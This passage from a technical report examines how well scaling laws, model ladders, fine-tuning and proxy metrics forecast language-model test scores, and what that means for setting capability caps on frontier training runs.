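with invented constants. If an ability appears at a loss of 0.90, it takes 87 units of computation to reach it. If the true threshold is 0.91, it takes only 53, and if it is 0.89, it takes 144.

The experiment also shows that small runs can give little warning of later gains. Apart from the three long runs, Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models from scratch, the largest using about a fiftieth of the computation of the 32-billion-parameter run. All 28 scored close to chance on the four difficult task sets, so a developer who had trained only those models would have seen a flat trend.

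### Luck in the training run

Almost everyone who plots these curves trains one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models at each size and changed only the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In one task, addition, the models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so they had to learn a method that works on longer numbers.

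At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the results for a single seed could show a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on which group each run fell into. The split persisted when the researchers replaced the right-or-wrong score with a continuous measure of loss, so the scoring rule alone can't explain it.

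These experiments showed a real threshold at three layers. Models with fewer layers never learned to add the longer numbers. At three layers, a few runs suddenly succeeded, but most runs failed until the models were larger. A developer who trained only one model of each size would probably have concluded that three-layer models were too small to learn the skill.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so they made 80 copies of Qwen2.5, an open model with half a billion parameters, replaced the last layers of each copy with different random weights, and trained the copies further. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the training data, some copies stayed near zero because they never learned to give a valid answer, while others reached at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. A version with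 1.5 billion parameters scored at about the level of guessing or higher every time. This suggests that luck matters most near the size at which an ability first appears, but nobody has run such an experiment on a frontier model.

Chance may also explain some curves that fall and then recover, like those on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the average among successful runs kept rising.

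This undermines the usual safety margin for a cap, which assumes that possible scores follow a bell curve. Suppose a planned run has a 20 percent chance of learning a skill and scoring 70, and an 80 percent chance of missing it and scoring 10. The average is 22 and the standard deviation is 24. A developer who assumed a bell curve would estimate a 6 percent chance of exceeding a cap of 60, but the true chance is 20 percent. If the developer trained three test models that each had a 30 percent chance of learning the skill, there would be a 34 percent chance that all three missed it and the scaling curve looked flat.

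### Fine-tuning small models to see a jump coming

If a jump is real, a developer might still predict it by making the ability appear in weaker models. Snell and colleagues (2024) do this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* by fine-tuning models on examples of the task. They vary the amount of fine-tuning data and fit what they call an emergence law, in which performance stays flat until the pretraining loss falls to a threshold and then rises linearly. The law also describes how the threshold moves with the amount of fine-tuning data. They extend the law to very little data to predict when a model will manage the task from just a few examples in its prompt.

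The method resembles the one in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, but it uses fine-tuning instead of hints in the prompt. How early it can predict an ability depends on how much fine-tuning moves the threshold. In the invented scaling law above, an ability that appears at a loss of 0.90 needs 87 units of computation. If heavy fine-tuning moves the threshold to 0.92, the ability first appears at 33 units, a bit more than a third of the computation. If fine-tuning moves it to 0.95, the ability appears at about an eleventh of the computation. In practice the warning would come later, because fitting the law takes several models that already show the ability after fine-tuning.

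Even a short warning would be useful to a developer that increases its computation in modest steps. But the developer has to choose the task beforehand and collect training examples for it. For a dangerous skill, this means teaching small models the very skill the cap is meant to prevent, using examples that may themselves be hazardous.

### When the hazard is all-or-nothing

For many of the dangers that a cap is meant to prevent, what matters is whether an attempt succeeds, even though the mirage argument treats the right-or-wrong score as a distortion of something smoother. An attacker who completes only 27 of the 30 steps needed to shut down a power station has not shut it down. If the steps are as independent as in the table, the jump in the chance of success from 4 to 74 percent is also a jump in the danger, however gradually each step improves.

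A developer can still use the smooth metric to prepare for this, but only if it knows which steps to measure and how reliable they must be before the attack becomes a serious threat. Suppose the developer wants to keep the success rate of a 30-step attack below 5 percent, which requires keeping reliability per step below 90.5 percent. If forecasts of reliability have a standard error of two percentage points, a margin of two standard errors lowers the highest permitted forecast to 86.5 percent. A model at that level completes the whole attack about once in 80 attempts, so the developer would have to stop at a model that looks nearly harmless on an ordinary test of complete attacks.

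Even 5 percent may be too high, because an attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt has a 4 percent chance of working, 20 independent attempts have a 56 percent chance of producing at least one success. The right limit depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the defenders notice the failures, and a test of the model can't measure either.

Averages can also hide a single weak step. Suppose a model performs 29 of the 30 steps with 99.9 percent reliability and the other with 5 percent. Its average reliability is about 97 percent, but it completes the attack only about 5 percent of the time. If the next model performs the weak step as reliably as the others, the average rises by about three points, while the success rate rises to 97 percent. The results on addition suggest that a model can acquire a skill this abruptly, because it either learns the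 method or doesn't. The developer would have to track each step separately and know which one was making the attack fail.

Researchers found the thresholds in this literature by training models that crossed them. Du and colleagues could place the MMLU threshold at a loss of 2.2 because they had models with losses above and below it. GPT-3's developers misjudged Word in Context because none of their models had crossed its threshold. Under a cap on a dangerous ability, the first model to cross the threshold already breaches the cap. Unless fine-tuning or hints reveal the ability earlier, the developer has to judge how much reliability an attack needs, and set the limit accordingly, before any model has carried one out.

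## Model ladders: predicting test scores from small training runs

On many tests, small models already do somewhat better than guessing, so a developer can try to forecast a large model's score from a series of small training runs. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this series a model ladder in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They first predict a loss from the model's size and data, then predict the score from that loss. When they tried to predict scores from size and data in a single step, their average error was more than 30 points.

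Bhagia and colleagues set out to predict the test scores of two models from OLMo 2, an open family developed by the Allen Institute for AI. One has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. The ladder has four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each size was trained four times, on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla work had found 20 to be the best use of computation. All sixteen runs had the same data mix and basic design as the two target models. Together the runs took 5.2 × 10²¹ operations, just under 1 percent of the computation used for the targets.

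### From size and data to a score

This method uses a task loss, which measures how well the model predicts the correct answers to one particular test. It is the negative log-probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Bhagia and colleagues assume that task loss follows the same law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to general loss, with a floor, a term for limited model size and a term for limited data.

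They then convert the task loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

A model with a high task loss scores at chance level, and a model with a very low one gets nearly everything right. The constant b is the accuracy at very low loss, a is negative and sets how far accuracy drops from b to chance level, L₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint, and k sets how steep the curve is.

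The researchers fitted the loss formula's five constants to the final losses of the sixteen runs, and fitted the sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints. They also added an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, to stop the sigmoid from taking an absurd shape on tests where the ladder models do poorly.

For MMLU, the set of exams in 57 subjects, the fitted formulas are

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

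Acc = 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

The table applies them to the smallest and largest ladder runs and to the smaller target.

| Model and training data | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million parameters, 3.8 billion tokens | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1.43 | 27% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 256 billion tokens | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 39% |
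| 6.9 billion parameters, 3.95 trillion tokens | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 52% |

These scores only approximate the real forecast, because Bhagia and colleagues publish rounded exponents. Using 0.225 instead of 0.23 as the exponent for model size would lower the last score by about two points. The real forecast was off by 0.6 points, and the errors reported in the paper imply that the model scored about 49 percent.

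In this experiment, the researchers calculate the model's loss on the text of each option and count the option with the lowest loss as its answer. When the prompt instead lists the options and asks for a letter, small models do no better than chance on MMLU, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. Bhagia and colleagues could forecast scores in that format only by using checkpoints from the target runs, up to about halfway through training for the 7-billion-parameter model and a quarter of the way for the 13-billion one. Those forecasts were off by less than half a point, but a developer would have to start the large run to make them.

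### Accurate on four tests, less so on four others

The ladder forecasts had the following errors, in percentage points.

| Test | Questions | Error, 7 billion | Error, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
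| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error is 1.1 points on the first four tests and 6.9 on the other four. Bhagia and colleagues attribute the larger errors partly to noise. On some tests, loss and accuracy fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, which makes the curves hard to fit. Across ten tests, the correlation between noise in the loss and the error in converting loss to accuracy was 0.82. They suggest measuring this noise on the largest ladder model, so that a developer can tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. But much of the correlation comes from Winogrande, a very noisy test they left out of the main experiment. Without it, the correlation calculated from their table is only about 0.33.

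They also give the small number of questions on some tests as a reason for forecast errors. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so chance alone gives its scores a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 on MMLU. But this can't explain the errors on ARC-Challenge, where the forecasts were off by more than 10 points and the standard error is about 1.4.

The fitted constants suggest that the ARC-Challenge miss may also come from dividing the loss wrongly between model size and data. In the MMLU fit, limited size adds 0.31 to the loss of the largest ladder model and 0.21 to that of the 7-billion-parameter target. In the ARC-Challenge fit, it adds only 0.04 and 0.01, so the target's greater size barely lowers the predicted loss, which turned out 7 percent too high. Sixteen runs are not many for estimating five constants, and a fit can match every small model while still getting this division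 wrong.

For a capability cap, the direction of these errors is a bigger problem than their size, because the target models did better than forecast on both ARC tests. A developer judging its method by only the first four tests would have seen an average error of 1.1 points. If the errors followed a bell curve, that would imply a standard error of about 1.4 points and a safety margin of just under 3 points. The 7-billion-parameter model exceeded its ARC-Challenge forecast by more than 10 points, far outside that margin.

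Changing the intermediate loss reduces prediction error on some tests and increases it on others. When Bhagia and colleagues used general loss on web text instead of task loss, the errors fell to 0.9 and 2.5 points on ARC-Challenge but rose to 1.1 and 2.6 points on MMLU. They could compare the two methods because they already had the target models' scores, but a developer would have to choose one before training.

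Forecasts also tend to be less accurate when the ladder uses far less computation than the target. When the ladder used only a thousandth of the target's computation, its error on MMLU rose from about 1 percent of the true score to about 12 percent. Bhagia and colleagues also used the full ladder to forecast a 32-billion-parameter model, which took more than 200 times as much computation as all the ladder runs combined. The errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

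### Meta's forecast for Llama 3

Meta had already used a two-step forecast for a much larger model, the 405-billion-parameter flagship described in the Llama Team's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Pretraining it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost 50 times as many as the largest Llama 2 model. Meta first related computation to the log-probability of the correct answers on ARC Challenge, then related that log-probability to accuracy. The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude and only slightly underestimated the flagship's final score.

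This is the longest extrapolation of a test score among the two-step forecasts here, and Meta made it for a model that competed with GPT-4. But it covers only one test, which was easy for a model of this size. After post-training, the flagship scored 96.9 percent on ARC Challenge. A sigmoid is almost flat near the top, so even a large error in the predicted loss barely changes the predicted score. The same error could matter far more on a test where the model was halfway up the curve.

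Meta's engineering choices probably helped too. It used a standard dense model instead of a mixture of experts to keep training as stable as possible, and it kept post-training fairly simple because more complex reinforcement learning tends to be less stable and harder to scale.

### Sorting questions by difficulty

Even within one test, different questions can follow different curves. Some are already easy for small models, while scores on others improve steadily with scale or stay at zero. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance therefore fit a separate curve to each group of similar questions to predict the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens.

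They trained eight smaller models, from 122 million to 12 billion parameters, and gave each one 100 attempts at every question. The pass rates of the eight models on a question serve as a profile of its difficulty. An algorithm then groups questions with similar profiles, with at least ten in each group, and the researchers fit

y(C) = g + (1 − g)·e^(−a·C^(−b) − c)

to each group. Here y is accuracy, C is computation and g is the score from guessing. The constants a and b set how accuracy climbs, and c allows for a ceiling below 100 percent. With g and c at zero, the formula has the same form as OpenAI's law for GPT-4's coding scores. Grouping questions of similar difficulty also makes it safer to convert that law's mean log pass rates into average scores.

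Xu and colleagues discard groups of questions whose accuracy barely grows or whose curve levels off too low, and forecast the target model's score on the rest. The groups they kept covered about 94 percent of the questions in MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 81 percent of MATH (competition maths problems), and 52 percent of BIG-Bench Hard (difficult BIG-bench tasks). They then use a second curve to convert the score on these questions into a score on the full test.

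The abstract gives an average error of 1.36 points over eight tests, but the table of results gives 1.63, with a largest error of 2.38. Fitting one curve to each whole test gave an average error of 3.10 points, and using general training loss as an intermediate step gave 5.29. The method is also unusual in covering maths and programming problems, which require the model to write out a solution.

However, this result depends on a finished model from outside the ladder. Xu and colleagues use the scores of a model about as large as the target, such as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, to fix the shape of the conversion curve. Without those scores, the average error rises to 3.96 points and the largest to 8.80. A developer building the most capable model yet would have no finished model at that level to use.

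The method sets aside questions that no small model ever solves, because nobody can tell from scores of zero when a larger model will begin to succeed. The conversion curve estimates their contribution to the overall score from the easier questions. This worked well for the 70-billion-parameter model, but the tasks that matter for a cap may all be ones that no small model solves.

Xu and colleagues also challenge the idea that loss determines ability, which Du and colleagues supported with their own models. ByteDance's smaller models could score higher than its larger ones on the C-Eval benchmark at the same training loss. Scores on grade-school maths problems also depended on how the researchers varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights during training. A limit on training loss would therefore allow somewhat different levels of ability in different models.

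### Forecasts from partly trained models

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network instead of a fixed formula to forecast a model's test scores over the rest of its training run. The network receives the test scores so far, the amount of computation between successive scores, and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to about 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It learned from 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks.

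After the first 20 percent of a new run, the network predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. Logistic laws, which use the same sigmoid as the model ladder, had an error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss. Most of the improvement came from using the history of scores, since a version of the network that received no information about loss still achieved roughly 90 percent of it.

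The comparison also shows that the ladder's sigmoid depends on a fixed recipe. When Hu and colleagues applied their logistic laws to other model families, including one with a different architecture, their error was about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. The neural network again had the lowest error in this test, which covered models of up to 12 billion parameters.

The network also estimates its uncertainty by giving a range that should contain 80 percent of outcomes, and the range contained 77.6 percent. A developer could use such estimates to set a safety margin, but the network's highest estimate is a score that the model should exceed 10 percent of the time. A margin of two standard errors requires estimating the score that the model would exceed only about 2 percent of the time, which is much harder to check because such misses are rare.

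Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for signs of ability in models that still fail a task. They run an expert's solution through the model and record how well the model predicts each token. One of their 80 measures is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely guesses. A model that could never find the crucial step of a proof may still assign it a high probability when given the earlier steps. In most of the experiments, the experts were stronger AI models, but human solutions would work too.

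Patel and colleagues first used combinations of these measures to rank 18 models on six difficult tests of reasoning and knowledge. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true rankings, compared with 0.36 for rankings by loss on web text. Such rankings help a developer choose between models, but applying a cap requires knowing how capable a model is, and a ranking doesn't measure how far apart the models are.

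Patel and colleagues also forecast scores during the training of OLMo-3-7B, a later model in the same open family. They used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps to predict its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. Their forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 points on ten multiple-choice tests, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computation. The error ranged from 0.1 points on MMLU to 6.9 on OpenBookQA, where the forecast from computation was almost exact. On the harder reasoning tests, they extrapolated only the proxy measures, not the scores.

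### What a cap on a frontier run would lack

The forecasts cover very different distances, measured as the target's computation divided by that of the largest run or latest checkpoint behind the forecast.

| Method | Distance | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model ladder (7 and 13 billion parameters) | 80 and 200 times | 1.1 on four tests, 6.9 on four others |
| Llama 3 forecast | about 10,000 times | slightly too low on one test |
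| Clustering by difficulty | 27 times | 1.6 |
| Neural predictor | up to 5 times, within a run | 2.0 |
| Proxy metrics | 18 times, within a run | 2.4 |

The errors come from different tests and aren't directly comparable. Meta's forecast and the ladder's forecast for the 32-billion-parameter model both extrapolate by more than a factor of about 200 in computation. The 32-billion-parameter model took nearly 600 times as much computation as the largest ladder run. A frontier developer could keep to a factor of 200 if it were willing to pay for large enough ladder runs. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo model took about 1 percent of Llama 3's computation, so the largest models in a frontier ladder could be capable themselves. ByteDance spent about 5 percent of its target's computation on small models.

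A developer can also keep the same recipe at every size, as Bhagia and colleagues did, if it fixes its design and data before building the ladder. This is harder over a long project, because a developer that finds a better data mix halfway through the large run will want to use it. The forecast will then be for a different model from the one being trained. Even under a fixed recipe, many tasks follow no reliable law, and some researchers prefer to fit scores directly to computation.

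Suitable tests are harder to find. Bhagia and colleagues used large public tests on which their small models showed some ability, and excluded two that were too noisy. But a developer can't ignore a test of cyberattacks just because its results are noisy. Such tests may also have few tasks. With 40 tasks and a true success rate of 50 percent, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and any error in the forecast adds to that.

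Most of these methods also need short answers with known wording. A developer can calculate the task loss on the answer "Paris", but an attack on a computer network may take hundreds of steps and succeed in many different ways, so there is no single correct text on which to calculate the loss. Patel and colleagues' method could use an expert's record of one successful attack. It wouldn't train the small models on that record, which makes it safer than fine-tuning them on the dangerous skill, but somebody would still have to write and store a collection of working attacks. Patel and colleagues have not tested the method on agentic tasks, in which a model takes a long series of actions with tools.

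The largest gap is probably between the base model and the finished product. Bhagia and colleagues forecast OLMo 2's scores before annealing, a last phase of pretraining on high-quality data, and Xu and colleagues also leave annealing out. A cap has to cover what the model can do after annealing, post-training and elicitation. A developer could put every model in its ladder through these later stages, but the gains may vary with model size. When Meta included maths training problems in the annealing data, its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on grade-school maths improved by 24 percent, while the 405-billion-parameter model's score hardly improved.

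## Lourie and colleagues' count of tasks that scale predictably

Researchers who build model ladders mostly choose tests on which their small models already show some ability. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined a wider collection of 46 tasks and found that scores followed a predictable trend on 18 of them, or 39 percent.

They took the scores from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, who had trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models learned from one of three text collections: C4 and RefinedWeb, which are both filtered web text, and RedPajama, a mixture that also includes code. Gadre and colleagues had proposed this law for the average share of wrong answers:

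Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss on held-out text, and researchers fit ε, k and γ. If the law holds, a plot of the error against e^(−γL) is a straight line, which a forecaster can extend. Lourie and colleagues called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a transformation of this kind. They sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves and gave no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so someone else might count a few more or fewer than 18. They also didn't forecast any held-out model's score, so the 39 percent is not a success rate for forecasts.

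### How the other 28 tasks behaved

On some of the remaining tasks, larger models did worse, and on others they improved but with a lot of noise. Lourie and colleagues call the other irregular patterns nonmonotonic, trendless and breakthrough scaling.

A nonmonotonic score changes direction as the loss falls. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, did this in Gadre and colleagues' results.

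A score is trendless when it has no visible relation to loss. *DataDecide* (2025) trained a second group of models, using 25 different text collections. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in these models because they covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend appeared in the wider range that Gadre and colleagues had covered. A developer with a short ladder of models could easily miss a trend for the same reason.

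In breakthrough scaling, the score follows an S-shaped curve, as GPT-3's did on three-digit addition. The rest of such a curve is hard to predict from its flat part. For example, two hypothetical S-curves for a four-option test could both climb from 25 to 100 percent with the same steepness (k = 10 in the model ladder's formula), but with midpoints at losses of 2.4 and 2.0. At a loss of 3.0, both predict a score within 0.2 percentage points of guessing, but at a loss of 2.2, the first predicts 91 percent and the second 34 percent.

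Some of the 28 tasks may have looked irregular only because the models were small. Gadre and colleagues restricted their own forecasts to the 17 of the 46 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. They wanted to measure "signal, not noise", so they left out tests such as MMLU, where scores were close to guessing. But CommonsenseQA, one of the irregular tasks, passed this filter.

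Even among tasks that pass the filter, forecasts for individual tasks can be poor. Gadre and colleagues predicted the error rates of models with 6.9 billion parameters from training runs that used at most a twentieth of the computation. Their forecast for the average error rate over the 17 tasks was off by 0.05 to 2.94 percent of the true value, depending on the training text. For HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, the forecast was off by 26 to 82 percent. If the true error rate were 30 percent, a forecast off by 82 percent would miss by about 25 percentage points.

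Averaging hides errors like these because errors in opposite directions cancel. With 17 independent errors, each typically 8 points, the average would typically be off by about 2 points. An accurate average helps a developer choose between training methods, but a capability cap concerns particular dangerous abilities.

### Changing the text or the test

To compare the losses of models trained on different text, researchers must measure them on the same held-out text. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of held-out text can determine which training text looks better. When they measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve relating HellaSwag score to loss. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared to do much better on HellaSwag, even at a higher loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation,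 the RedPajama models looked better than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4, but worse when it was measured on code.

The likely reason is that C4 contains little code. A model trained on C4 has to be stronger overall to reach a given loss on code, so at equal code loss it will tend to be better at reading English. The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons.

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared both in the data from Gadre and colleagues and in DataDecide. From DataDecide, they used 200 checkpoints from models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters. The two projects differed in model design, prompts, the number of worked examples and sometimes the number of answer options. CommonsenseQA results were nonmonotonic in the Gadre data but followed a clean scaling law in DataDecide. MMLU scores improved in both, but the shape of the curve and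 the amount of noise differed greatly. Evaluation software can also contain errors, and Lourie and colleagues dropped Social IQa because one version of the test had the wrong answers marked as correct.

A developer therefore can't assume that a forecast fitted to one training recipe holds for another. If the training data changes, the developer may predict the new model's loss correctly and still get its test score wrong, because the relation between loss and score has changed. The tests also have to stay the same for the forecast to hold, down to the prompts and answer options. Under a cap, a developer who changes the data after a forecast is approved needs to check the forecast again with small models trained on the new data.

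### Fitting accuracy directly to computation

The strongest reply comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that scores are predictable if researchers skip the intermediate loss and fit accuracy directly to computation. The paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, proposes

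−log(Q) = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training computation, and A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each test. The law assumes a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, which was 20 in the main experiments. It closely resembles OpenAI's law for GPT-4's coding scores, but it takes the logarithm of the overall accuracy, whereas OpenAI averaged the logarithms of pass rates on individual problems.

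On multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0:

Q′ = (Q − guessing score)/(1 − guessing score)

Suppose a small model scores 40 percent on a four-option test and a model with ten times the computation scores 55 percent. Their rescaled scores are 0.20 and 0.40, and the negative logarithms of those scores are 1.61 and 0.92, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.57. A model with 6.7 times the computation of the larger one would have a negative logarithm of about 0.58, which converts back to an accuracy of 67 percent.

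Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Their average errors on the held-out runs included these:

| Test | Error in points | Error relative to the score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.7 | 1.3% |
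| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| LBPP (harder Python problems) | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| Average of all twelve tests | 2.0 | 4.7% |

In a separate comparison, the direct law missed by an average of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to the second step, which amplifies errors in the loss forecast. On ARC-Challenge, one two-step version fitted the smaller runs better than a more flexible direct formula but predicted the larger runs less accurately. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate, which is another reason to be cautious about a count based on fit.

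The same group also fitted a law for the chance that at least one of several attempts at a coding problem succeeds. Its predictions for held-out HumanEval data were off by an average of 2.8 points. A similar law for cyberattacks might help a developer account for repeated attempts.

### Why the two findings differ

The two groups mostly tested different conditions. Lourie and colleagues included tasks on which small models did badly. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular tests and fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of computation, which varies by task. Their result shows that scores can often be extrapolated a short distance once an ability has appeared, but not how to predict its first appearance.

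They also found that the training data matter. When they trained models on C4 alone, the law still fitted eight tests well, but the models did no better than chance on code and maths. In the main experiments, 15 percent of the training data was code and 10 percent was mathematical reasoning. The errors in the table imply that the held-out models solved roughly a third of HumanEval and more than half of GSM8K. A developer who built a ladder on C4 alone would have seen no trend in either ability.

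Part of the disagreement may come from the definition of "predictable". Lourie and colleagues classify S-shaped curves as irregular because they are hard to extend. The Apple law is S-shaped, so it might describe some of the breakthrough tasks well if the small models had already left the flat part of the curve. Krajewski and colleagues didn't fit it to the 46 tasks.

Neither paper claims to settle the question for frontier models. Lourie and colleagues note that their two sources of data may share unknown biases, and that their conclusion applies to current practice. They point out that training neural networks was also notoriously unreliable until better methods made it routine. Krajewski and colleagues didn't test mixture-of-experts models or the effects of post-training, and they don't give calibrated ranges that a developer could use to set a safety margin.

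### Equal perplexity and equal capability

Loss can still be useful when nobody can predict a test score from it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, published in 2026, Lourie and colleagues rely on what they call the perplexity-capability correspondence, the idea that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even if nobody could have predicted those capabilities. The relation between loss and a test score may be noisy or change direction, but all the models follow the same curve.

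They checked this on six multiple-choice tests with models of up to 268 million parameters, all trained on the same text. On each test, models of different sizes and designs fell along the same curve. But models this small have few capabilities to compare, and two models that are both guessing will get similar scores even if their losses differ.

The claim goes back to *LLMs on the Line* (2025), by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one part of the training at a time, and found that the loss on a test followed

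L_test ≈ K·(L_text − E₁)^κ + E₂

where L_text is the loss on ordinary text, E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on the text and on the test, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data shifted this curve substantially. Changing the model's size, its design, the optimizer settings or the way the text was split into tokens usually made little difference.

Their results for two designs, Llama and Mamba, show how much more the data matter than the design. Each model in the table has about 420 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens from either C4 or FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

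| Design and training text | Average loss on five text collections | MMLU loss | HellaSwag loss | ARC-Easy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 5.27 |
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 5.73 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 6.34 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 6.25 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on ordinary text, but their losses on MMLU are 2.24 and 5.33. Someone who knew only their average loss would have judged them equally capable. When the two designs are trained on the same data, their losses are much closer. The FineWeb-Edu models, for example, still differ by 0.46 on ARC-Easy, or a factor of about 1.6 in probability.

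The correspondence also depends on other conditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied standard pretraining, and cite work in which gradually adding layers during training changed how perplexity translated into accuracy. Some models that used the same weights to read tokens and to predict them also departed from the common curve. The original finding concerns the loss on correct answers, which doesn't determine accuracy. The correspondence didn't hold exactly for ByteDance's models, whose scores could differ at the same training loss.

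If it holds well enough, a developer could test one model thoroughly and infer the abilities of a differently designed model trained on the same data to the same loss. This doesn't help with the first model to reach a new loss, or with another company's models, which are trained on different data.

### Using the 39 percent for a new task

Suppose a regulator wants to cap performance on a new kind of cyberattack test, and the developer has a forecast but no record of past forecasts on that test. To judge the forecast, the regulator could start from the share of tasks that scale predictably. If the 46 tasks were a random sample of all tasks, the true share could be from 26 to 54 percent. But researchers chose them as established tests for language models, and HellaSwag appears twice with different prompts. The share could be lower for long attacks in which every step must succeed, or higher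 for a developer with large ladder models, since some tasks may scale predictably only once models can do them.

Even as a rough guess, a 39 percent chance that a task is predictable has a large effect on the safety margin. Suppose, using invented numbers, that forecast errors are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points on predictable tasks and 15 on the others. A developer who treated the task as predictable would keep a margin of 4 points and permit forecasts of up to 56 under a cap of 60. At a forecast of 56, the actual chance of exceeding the cap would be about 25 percent. To reduce that to 2.3 percent, the developer would need a margin of 27 points and could permit forecasts only up to 33.

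A clean trend in the small runs would justify a smaller margin, but perhaps only slightly smaller. Suppose that 95 percent of predictable tasks look clean in small runs, and that 30 percent of unpredictable tasks do too. After seeing a clean trend, the regulator should put the chance that the task is predictable at 67 percent. The highest permitted forecast rises only from 33 to 38, because the remaining third of cases still produce most of the large errors. The count by Lourie and colleagues doesn't measure how often unpredictable tasks look clean in small runs, and that number matters as much as the 39 percent.

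The developer could get better evidence from the task itself by forecasting the scores of its largest ladder runs using only the smaller ones, then reporting the errors. It would have to keep the data and the test fixed. But if every ladder model fails the test, even a margin of 27 points would permit a run that a breakthrough could take past 60. The regulator would then have to require other evidence, such as fine-tuning experiments or tests of checkpoints.

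## Apollo Research's 2025 forecasts of agent scores, checked against 2026 results

A developer can make predictions by training a series of small models of increasing size, but outsiders usually see only a frontier model's release date and some of its test scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of public information to predict how well the best AI agents would score at the start of 2026. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and edit files over many steps. The paper forecast a trend over time, not the result of any particular training run. Several of the researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

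### Observational scaling laws

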